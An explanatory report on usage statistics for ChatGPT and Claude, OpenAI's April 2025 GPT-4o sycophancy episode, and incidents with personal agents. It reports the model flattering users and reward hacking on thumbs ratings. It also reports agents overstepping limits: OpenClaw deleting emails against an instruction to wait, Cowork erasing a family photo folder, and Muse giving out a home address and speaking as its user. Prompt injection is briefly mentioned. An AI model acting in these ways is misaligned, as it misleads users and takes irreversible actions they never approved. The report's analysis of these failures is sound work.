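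The resulting non-work share, 67.8%, can't be compared directly with the 73% reported for June 2025, because OpenAI recalculated the earlier months. The new series puts the non-work share at 48.4% in July 2024, while the paper put it at 53% a month earlier. Within the new series, the share is well above where it started.

The shifts between topics mostly continued. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives these figures for the 27 months:

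- Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%.
- Practical guidance rose from 26.1% to 28.1%, and has been the largest topic since March 2025.
- Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6%.
- Multimedia rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use because they leave out enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away.

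The share of messages sent by adults under 25 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share sent by people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

New features can change the mix of requests within weeks. Image requests jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained a new image generator, and then settled above their earlier level. After another image model came out in April 2026, multimedia reached 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). This demand would have been hard to predict from earlier logs.

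Work-related requests are often outside the user's field. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. Among messages specific to some occupation, the figure was 43.5%. A designer who expected people to ask only about their own occupation would miss many work requests. Requests outside the user's field may deserve extra testing, since the user is less likely to notice a wrong answer.

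### Whether people try more things over time

Most of the voice assistant users whom Luger and Sellen interviewed had settled for a few simple tasks. By contrast, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of people who joined between mid-October 2025 and May 1, 2026, and sorted their messages into 53 kinds. It followed them only to the end of May, so the six-month figures must come from people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of that period.

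The count of tasks is cumulative, so it can never fall. Suppose someone tries five kinds of task in the first month and four in each later month, three of them familiar and one new. After six months this person has tried ten kinds, twice as many as in the first month, but does fewer kinds each month than at the start. ChatGPT's users could therefore be narrowing their range, as Hicke and Tomlinson found with Copilot's, and still produce OpenAI's result.

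People also seem to do much of their exploring early. Someone whose monthly messages rose steadily by half over six months would send about seven and a half times as many messages in total as in the first month but, based on OpenAI's figures, would have tried only twice as many kinds of task.

The rise in messages could still be partly due to people discovering new uses, since someone who learns that ChatGPT can plan meals has a new reason to come back. But the models and features also improved over the same months. The people OpenAI followed for six months had all joined at about the same time, so most of them got the new image model in their fifth or sixth month. This makes it hard to separate the effect of their growing experience from the effect of the better product.

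Another possibility is that casual users left. OpenAI compared each person with their own first month, so the increase can't come simply from light users leaving and heavy users staying. But people who find more uses for ChatGPT are also more likely to stay. Suppose 100 people start at four messages a day, and six months later half send six and the rest have quit. Messages are up 50% among those who stayed but down 25% across the whole group. OpenAI excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but it does not say how it treated those who quit later.

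An older result suggests that departures are not the whole explanation. Chatterji and colleagues counted all the messages from ChatGPT's earliest users. The total fell somewhat during 2023, started growing again in late 2024, and reached a new high by 2025. People leaving can only reduce this total. By late 2024 these users had already had well over a year to explore, so better models and new features probably explain much of the rise. The researchers credit both better models and the slow discovery of new uses.

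OpenAI could separate the effect of new models from that of users' learning by comparing people who joined in different months. A new model would be the likely cause if everyone's use jumped on the same date, whereas learning would be more likely if each group's use rose at the same point after joining.

### How Claude's request mix changed

Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude to answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, including whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with its previous sample, from November 2025. Personal use of Claude's chat product rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while the share for the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%.

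Anthropic gives two main reasons for the wider spread of tasks. Programming was moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company counts separately from chat. More casual users were signing up from around February, and people were asking more about sports, products to buy and home maintenance.

The share of personal use rose partly because coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, while work stayed at about 46%. Coursework fell partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Excluding coursework, personal use rose less, from 43% to 48% of the remaining conversations.

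By the June 2026 report, Anthropic was sampling conversations every day. It found that personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common as average at 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. If every day were equally busy, personal use would average about 39% over a week. That is below February's 42%, but Anthropic had started counting chat together with Cowork, a product for longer tasks, so personal use of chat may not have fallen. Test prompts taken only from a Tuesday morning would include too few medical questions and too many business letters.

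Long-time users of Claude were more focused on work than newer users. Personal use made up 38% of conversations for people who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users. The ChatGPT study followed the same groups over time and found that early users moved toward personal requests. The two findings may not conflict, because Anthropic compared different people at one moment. Anthropic also points out that it cannot see people who joined a year ago and have since left.

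Experienced users were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds, although Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that they might be more inclined to hand over whole tasks.

### Comparing the two companies' figures

ChatGPT's non-work share was 67.8% in September 2026, and Claude's personal share was 42% in February 2026. But OpenAI's classifier labels everything as either work or not work, so homework counts as non-work. Claude's personal and coursework shares added up to 54% in both November 2025 and February 2026, so the rise in personal use that Anthropic reported would not have appeared under OpenAI's labels.

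The gap in programming between ChatGPT and Claude also depends on how it is measured. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, and they contrast this with 33% in an early Anthropic study, but that study covered only conversations that might relate to a job. Among ChatGPT's work messages, technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10%. Comparing only work use narrows the gap from about eightfold to about threefold, and much of the remaining difference is probably due to who uses each product.

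OpenAI labels single messages, while Anthropic labels whole conversations. Deming says in forklightning that many people keep one ongoing ChatGPT conversation that jumps between subjects. A single label for that whole conversation would leave out some of those subjects. OpenAI's label covers only the subject of the sampled message, which could be any of them.

### What it means that companies study themselves

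Only OpenAI and Anthropic can see these conversations in bulk, and they choose the categories. OpenAI's list has a single label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about a breast lump falls in the same category as one about shampoo. Outsiders can download the monthly totals and read the classifier's instructions, but they can't split that category and recount.

The companies also choose how to present their findings. OpenAI titled its August 2026 release "From asking to doing" and wrote that AI was becoming something people "put to work". Its main evidence was that people were more than twice as likely to request a piece of output at work as outside it. This compares two settings and does not show a change over time. In the year to June 2025, doing had declined relative to asking. The trend may have reversed since, but the release includes no figure showing this.

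OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see ChatGPT, and Rijo notes that it now sells ads shown to users of its Free and Go plans. But the studies are not simply marketing, because a company trying to sell ChatGPT to employers would be unlikely to announce by choice that work is a shrinking share of ChatGPT's use.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave outsiders more control. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) for themselves. The Stanford group found people delegating such work in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money.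 OpenAI's topic labels could not have shown this, because they classify requests by subject, not by stakes. The outside researchers still saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided whether it can expand it.

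## Personal advice and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT had used since May 2024. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On May 2 it published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explaining how it had trained and tested the model.

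### What the update changed

OpenAI shapes how ChatGPT responds partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the ratings are useful, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. The update included other changes too, including ones to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

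A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make training push a model toward flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main training signal and three points lower on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). If the main signal has 70%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

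### Four checks before release

OpenAI checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result | Why it missed the flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Some said it felt slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and some worried more about tone and style |
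| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Evidently good enough to proceed | A flattered user need not be malicious or ask about a dangerous subject |
| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of real users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it | People often like flattery |

The A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one among real users, was the only check that used live requests. OpenAI judged the new version by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. The thumbs ratings had just become part of the training reward, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned what OpenAI had trained it to do. A flaw that users liked could therefore get through both training and the test.

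OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the update. As Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out, its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Shortly before the update, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, cited evidence that chatbots can get better ratings by being sycophantic. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not turned their work into a release test.

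### The decision to launch

A few testers were uneasy about the update, but it scored well and users liked it. OpenAI decided to launch it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that takes its title from OpenAI's.

It is easier to see in hindsight that the testers' doubts mattered. They had not clearly identified flattery, and the post-mortem gives no figure for how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If they dislike half of all updates, their doubts are weak evidence. Still, the update changed the model's personality and helpfulness and had no obvious urgency, so another week of conversations with the model would have done little harm.

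OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. It had not announced the update because it expected users to notice little difference. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

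### Whether personal advice was the problem

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". This use had not been a primary focus.

There is a good argument that unforeseen use had little to do with the failure. The model changed on April 25 without any sudden change in what people asked it. Flattery is also a fault in answers to requests that OpenAI certainly expected, such as those for honest comments on a business plan. Georgetown Law describes the episode as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. If that is right, OpenAI needed a better reward and a sycophancy test, and could have developed both without knowing how many people asked for personal advice.

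This explanation of the flattery seems right, but what a rating means also depends on what the person asked for. Someone who asks for code can run it, and may give a thumbs-down because it failed. Someone who asks whether their partner is being unreasonable can't test the answer that way and may rate it by how it feels.

Chatterji and colleagues found that satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one for "self-expression", the highest ratio of any topic. This topic covers small talk, relationships, personal reflection and role-play. The measure did not use ratings, and the ratio may be high because ChatGPT was good at these conversations. But if people also rate agreeable answers more highly in personal conversations, growth in such conversations would push a ratings-based reward further toward flattery.

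Sycophancy is also more harmful in personal use, since encouraging someone to act on an angry impulse usually does more damage than overpraising their poem. The reward probably caused the sycophancy, but OpenAI's underestimate of personal use helps explain why it had not treated sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI had imagined such use. Its earlier ban on erotica came partly from concern about emotional attachment to chatbots. But it seems to have misjudged how common personal use had become, though the post-mortem gives no figures. Total ChatGPT traffic grew nearly sixfold in the year to June 2025. Even if relationships and personal reflection had stayed at 1.9% of messages, their average share over roughly that period, they would have grown from about 9 million messages a day to 50 million.

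### How common personal and emotional use is

Chatterji and colleagues' 1.9% is a share of messages, whereas Anthropic counts conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations from spring 2025. It excluded requests for stories and other content, and kept conversations in which people had an emotional or psychological need, such as counseling or company. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a different definition, which covered people asking what they should do in their own lives, including about careers and money, in about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user.

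Four surveys asked people to report what they had done. Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The Pew Research Center surveyed American adults (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI as a secret confidant*), and the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University surveyed American adults who use the internet (2026). Another poll covered people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*).

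| Source | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, 0.4% games and role-play |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations | 2.9% emotional, of which companionship and role-play were under 0.5% of all conversations |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude conversations, one per user | About 6% personal guidance |
| Pew, in O'Sullivan | US adults | 10% emotional support or advice, 4% company |
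| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | 27% social interactions with AI |
| Ipsos BVA, in Insurance Journal | Europeans aged 11 to 25 | Nearly half have discussed intimate or personal matters |
| Gallup, in Gault | People aged 15 to 22 | 68% asked for advice, 33% used AI as a companion |

Most of the gap between the logs and the surveys arises because the logs count messages and the surveys count people. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. If 2% of each person's messages were about personal matters, everyone would send one about every two weeks. A count of messages would then give 2%, but a survey asking whether people had ever sent one would give 100%.

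The studies also define their categories differently. "Advice" in a survey may include which phone to buy. Chatterji and colleagues put health questions and how-to advice under practical guidance, and how-to advice alone made up 8.5% of messages. Wording probably also explains much of the gap between the 4% of Americans who told Pew they used chatbots for company and the 27% in the Elon survey, which counted a wider range of social and personal uses. The rise from 2.9% to 6% in Anthropic's studies does not show that personal use doubled, because the later study included subjects such as careers and personal finance even when the user had no emotional need.

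Age also matters, because the ChatGPT and Claude figures cover adults, while Gallup and Ipsos BVA surveyed many teenagers. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the share among all adults.

A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. But the ranking was based on online posts and articles, and Chatterji and colleagues think this made it unrepresentative. People are probably more likely to write about using a chatbot to get through a divorce than about using one to shorten an email.

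### A small number of heavy users

People also vary widely in how much they use ChatGPT for emotional support, which an average share does not show. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection or a request for support. They followed about 6,000 mainly English-speaking people who were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most signs, most of these users showed the sign rarely, but a few showed it in over half of their conversations. In a separate sample from late 2024, most of the signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

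The researchers also ran a 28-day trial that 981 people completed, out of 2,539 recruited. They assigned each participant to use text or one of two voice personalities, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they chose. On average, people became less lonely over the four weeks but socialized less. Those who spent the most time using ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialized less than other participants.

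This doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely, because participants chose how much to talk beyond the required five minutes a day, and those who were already lonely may have talked more. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but likewise could not tell which came first.

### A fraction of a percent of 700 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis or of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. Applying the percentages to July's traffic gives approximate weekly numbers:

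| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the count of users included only explicit signs, while the count of messages also included implicit ones and thoughts of suicide without a plan.

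Classifier errors distort rare topics the most, so they matter even more at percentages this small. A classifier with a 90% hit rate and a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would measure a true share of 0.15% as 0.23%. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its figures considerably. Even a true share of 0.05% would mean 350,000 people a week.

A company would learn little from an ordinary A/B test about how a new model responds to these people. In a test with 100,000 users, about 150 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the new model upset all of them and nobody else, overall satisfaction would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points, which better answers about recipes could easily offset. Random samples of messages have a similar problem, since 1,000 messages would include an average of 0.5 with signs of suicidal thoughts. Testers therefore have to seek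 out such conversations or write them.

### New tests and rules

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when they were hard to quantify. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its new model, included sycophancy scores, where lower is better. On prompts resembling real traffic, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, so the model may have learned to score well with the grader. If the tests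 used a similar grader, they would overstate the improvement. Thumbs-up ratings had similarly been a poor check on a model trained to earn them.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it was still developing tests for emotional dependence and some forms of mental distress, which it said were difficult to measure partly because they seemed rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of new tests run in October on both the August model and an updated one. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI had built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low and don't measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. But they show that OpenAI had released a model with serious weaknesses in personal conversations three months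 after saying it needed to treat such conversations with great care.

As a check that did not depend on an automated grader, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare answers to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so they partly disagreed about what makes a good answer.

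OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard release tests. It also added guidance to the Model Spec that ChatGPT should respect people's real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. It began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

### Evidence from Claude in 2026

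Anthropic's 2026 study of real requests for guidance found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations (12% × 25% = 3 points out of 9). Anthropic therefore started with relationships, even though the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality.

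Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Users might push back by, for example, objecting to its first answer or adding a long one-sided account of what a partner had done. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations with these patterns and trained newer models on them. It then tested the models by giving them the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too.

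Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training data, because much else had changed between the models. It also used Claude for the grading, and people checked only a small subset of the results. The study suggests that a company can find out which personal requests its assistant handles badly and improve those answers, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT.

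Reducing flattery still leaves open what counts as good advice. Anthropic says Claude is not designed to provide professional care, and that it appropriately recommends human help with high-stakes questions, such as those about medication, debt or immigration. Some users told Claude they came to it because they could not find or afford a professional. A test that rewards Claude for recommending a professional would give a good score to an answer these users can't use.

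## Claude Code, a programming tool used for other work

Most of the assistants discussed so far returned text, and a person decided what to do with it. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in 2025, acts on the user's computer. Like OpenAI's Codex, it is an agent. It can use the user's files and the command line, where programmers control a computer by typing commands. A developer might ask it to fix a bug, and it would read the relevant files, edit them, run the program's tests and try again if the tests failed.

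Claude Code's programming work depends on running commands, which can also rename holiday photos, download a web page or switch on any appliance that software can control. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, calls Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool". Its name and command line made it look like a tool for developers, and the command line puts off most people who don't program.

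### What people did with it

According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and they did, but they soon began using it "for almost everything else". Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted that people were using it to research holidays, make slides, clean up their email, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive, monitor plants and control an oven. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, mentions marketing and data staff at the company who used Claude Code instead of the chat window.

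Anthropic may have been less surprised than this suggests. Cherny also described a plan to build strong coding skills first, test them with technical customers and then offer them more widely (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*). Both accounts could be true if the company planned to reach a wider public eventually but did not expect programmers to be the first to use the tool for other work.

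Cherny's list doesn't show how common each use is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. About 56% involved writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. Another 17% involved running software, 14% planning or exploring, and 13% data analysis and documents. The share for data analysis and documents grew from about 10% to 20% over the seven months, even though people could also use Cowork for such work from January.

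Each session received a single label, so if a lawyer had Claude Code write a script to find missing clauses in contracts, the session would count as coding. The 13% therefore leaves out many people who programmed only because it was the quickest way to do some other job.

### What Anthropic changed in Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a tab in its Mac app for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. The team built it in about a week and a half, largely using Claude Code. Within a month, Anthropic extended Cowork to cheaper plans, business accounts and Windows.

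Cowork uses the same agent as Claude Code. Willison says the difference between the two is "not a lot", citing a less intimidating window and a sandbox that users don't have to set up. The sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one. Users choose which folders Claude can see, and it can't read or edit files anywhere else. They can also connect it to outside services or a web browser. Anthropic said Claude would ask before taking "any significant actions".

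The launch post warned that Claude could delete files if told to and might misread an instruction, so users should give "very clear guidance" about this. It also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to find. Anthropic's help page advised people to keep financial documents away from Cowork, which is hard to reconcile with one of the company's own suggested uses, making a list of expenses from a pile of screenshots. The page also advised people to watch for suspicious actions, but Willison thought it unfair to ask people who don't program to recognize them.

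In the same post, Anthropic said it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people would use it for, and encouraged users to "try things you don't expect to work". Such experiments are usually harmless with a chatbot, but with Cowork people would be running them in a folder of their own files, which a mistake could damage.

Anthropic had an easier choice than Microsoft, which had capped Bing's unplanned conversations, or Latitude, which had filtered AI Dungeon's unplanned stories. Anthropic's customers were already paying, most of the known uses were harmless chores, and a failure was more likely to result in lost files than in an alarming transcript in a newspaper. Facebook M's testers had also asked for harmless things, but each odd errand took up a trainer's time, whereas Claude Code could already do the work. Anthropic opened the agent to many more people while limiting how much of the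 computer it could reach.

Claude Code's command line kept out most people who could not read a command, so its early users were unusually well placed to notice a bad one. That safeguard disappeared when everyone else got the same agent, and the early users' experience was a poor guide to what would happen then.

### What people use Cowork for

In July 2026, when Cowork came to phones and the web, Anthropic published a study of 1.2 million anonymized sessions, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The sessions ran from May 11 to 31 and came from more than 600,000 organizations. Software assigned each to one of 20 categories. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* gives the main shares:

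| Category | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales operations | 4.0% |
| Personal assistance | 3.8% |

The largest category includes combining status updates into one report, writing checklists for new staff and reconciling spreadsheets. It is probably so large because the list of categories had no separate entries for marketing, finance or human resources. Nearly a sixth of sessions were technical, although the product was meant for non-technical work.

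Only about 5% of sessions were personal, although most of Cherny's examples were household errands. A designer who planned Cowork around those examples would have tested it mainly on tasks that made up few of the sessions. The study capped the number of sessions it sampled each hour, so it undercounted busy periods. If the busy periods were office hours, the true share of personal use was lower.

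The categories also don't show what an agent did, which is the most important thing to know about it. A request for a list of duplicate files and a request for Cowork to delete them could both count as business operations.

### How much people hand over

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index found that producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

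A model also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code sessions used Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but among sessions on the mid-range model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points.

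So the product seems to affect how much people delegate, as Anthropic concludes. Another explanation is that people who are comfortable delegating choose Claude Code. Researchers would have to follow the same people across both products to separate the two explanations. The figures for Cowork include ordinary chat, so it's also unclear from them whether Cowork's users behave more like programmers or more like people chatting.

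In the study of Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Coding sessions showed clear evidence of success 34% of the time for software professionals and 29% of the time for people in other occupations. Knowing the task mattered more than occupation. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task showed clear evidence of success 15% of the time, about half the rate of other sessions.

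This is good news for an accountant automating an accounting job. But the researchers judged success from transcripts, where they could see passing tests or a satisfied user. Neither would show whether the agent had also deleted a folder that nobody had missed yet.

### Clearing out an inbox

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about which emails to delete, but an agent may have deleted them by the time the user reads its reply. An agent also has more chances to go wrong. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, gave the example of a system that gets 95% of individual steps right. If errors are independent, it would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99.9% per step, one 20-step task in 50 would still contain a mistake. Most mistakes do little damage because an agent can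 often notice a failed command and try another, but a deletion may be impossible to undo.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had an accident of this kind in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent running on a small computer in Yue's home. Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It then deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue could not stop it by phone and ran to the computer.

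Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a smaller inbox, where it behaved well. The real inbox was probably too big for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When a session fills the window, the software compresses earlier material into a summary, and Yue's instruction seems to have been lost that way, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her test covered the right kind of request but with less text, much as Microsoft had tested Bing with too few long conversations.

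To suggest deletions, the agent needed only to read the mail. It could also delete, and a sentence in its instructions was all that held it back. How much a lost sentence matters depends on what the agent has permission to do:

| What the agent can do | If it loses the instruction to wait | What the user has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | It can still only make suggestions | The suggestions |
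| Delete after the user clicks "approve" | The mail program still waits for the click | Each batch, before approving it |
| Move mail to the trash | Mail vanishes from the inbox, but the user can restore it for a while | The trash, before it empties |
| Delete permanently | The mail is gone unless a backup exists | Nothing useful remains to check |

Asking for approval works only if people read what they approve, and many won't after dozens of requests. Willison, a very experienced programmer, admits he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks off. People who can't read commands are worse off, because seeing a command in an approval box gives them little basis for deciding.

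### Fifteen years of photos

On February 7, 2026, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Cowork deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude said its script had run "rm -rf" on what it thought was a separate, empty folder. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving the files to the Trash. Apple's support staff helped Davidov recover the photos from an online backup.

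The account is Davidov's own, but it illustrates the limits of Cowork's protections. The virtual machine could keep Claude away from the rest of the computer, but Davidov had given it access to the part that held the photos. Two weeks earlier, Cherny had told Nolan that Anthropic had added protection against deletion after another user lost files. It is unclear what that protection covered, but it did not prevent the deletion of Davidov's photos.

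Anthropic also expected requests like this one, since it advertises sorting a cluttered desktop as a use for Cowork. Agents were already destroying data in ordinary programming work. Landymore mentions an agent from the startup Replit that deleted a company's database in the summer of 2025, and one from Google that a programmer said had wiped a hard drive when it was supposed to clear a cache. Programmers usually keep old versions of their code that they can restore, but few people do that with family photos. The same mistake can therefore do more harm with household files than with code, even if the agent makes it no more often.

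### Muse and Dots

Meta and OpenAI have since released personal agents for the general public, and they now advertise the kinds of errands that were unplanned in Claude Code. Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, and purchases averaged over $200. Meta had planned for shopping and arranged payments with Stripe, a payments company, but it underestimated the demand. In the first week it had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits because volumes were "above what any of us expected". Meta hasn't said what share of use shopping makes up, and it has reason to emphasize shopping because it plans to charge businesses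 for sales that Muse helps to complete.

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, partly as an experiment. Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out and knew nothing about it (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

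At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had given Muse standing permission to answer Marketplace messages but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Robb probably took the permission to mean answering questions about a keyboard. But a reply can also invite someone over or give out an address, and a shared address can't be taken back the way a deleted photo can be restored from a backup. A user can tell very little from a permission to "send messages" about what might follow.

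OpenAI released its agents, called Dots, to its highest-paying individual subscribers in September and to those on the $20 plan in December. Computing costs were one reason for starting small. Sam Altman also said a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people use the agents (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Dots need the user's approval to make purchases. A new screen also lets people stop or redirect a task from their phones, which Yue had been unable to do, but it will help only if they are looking at it at the time.

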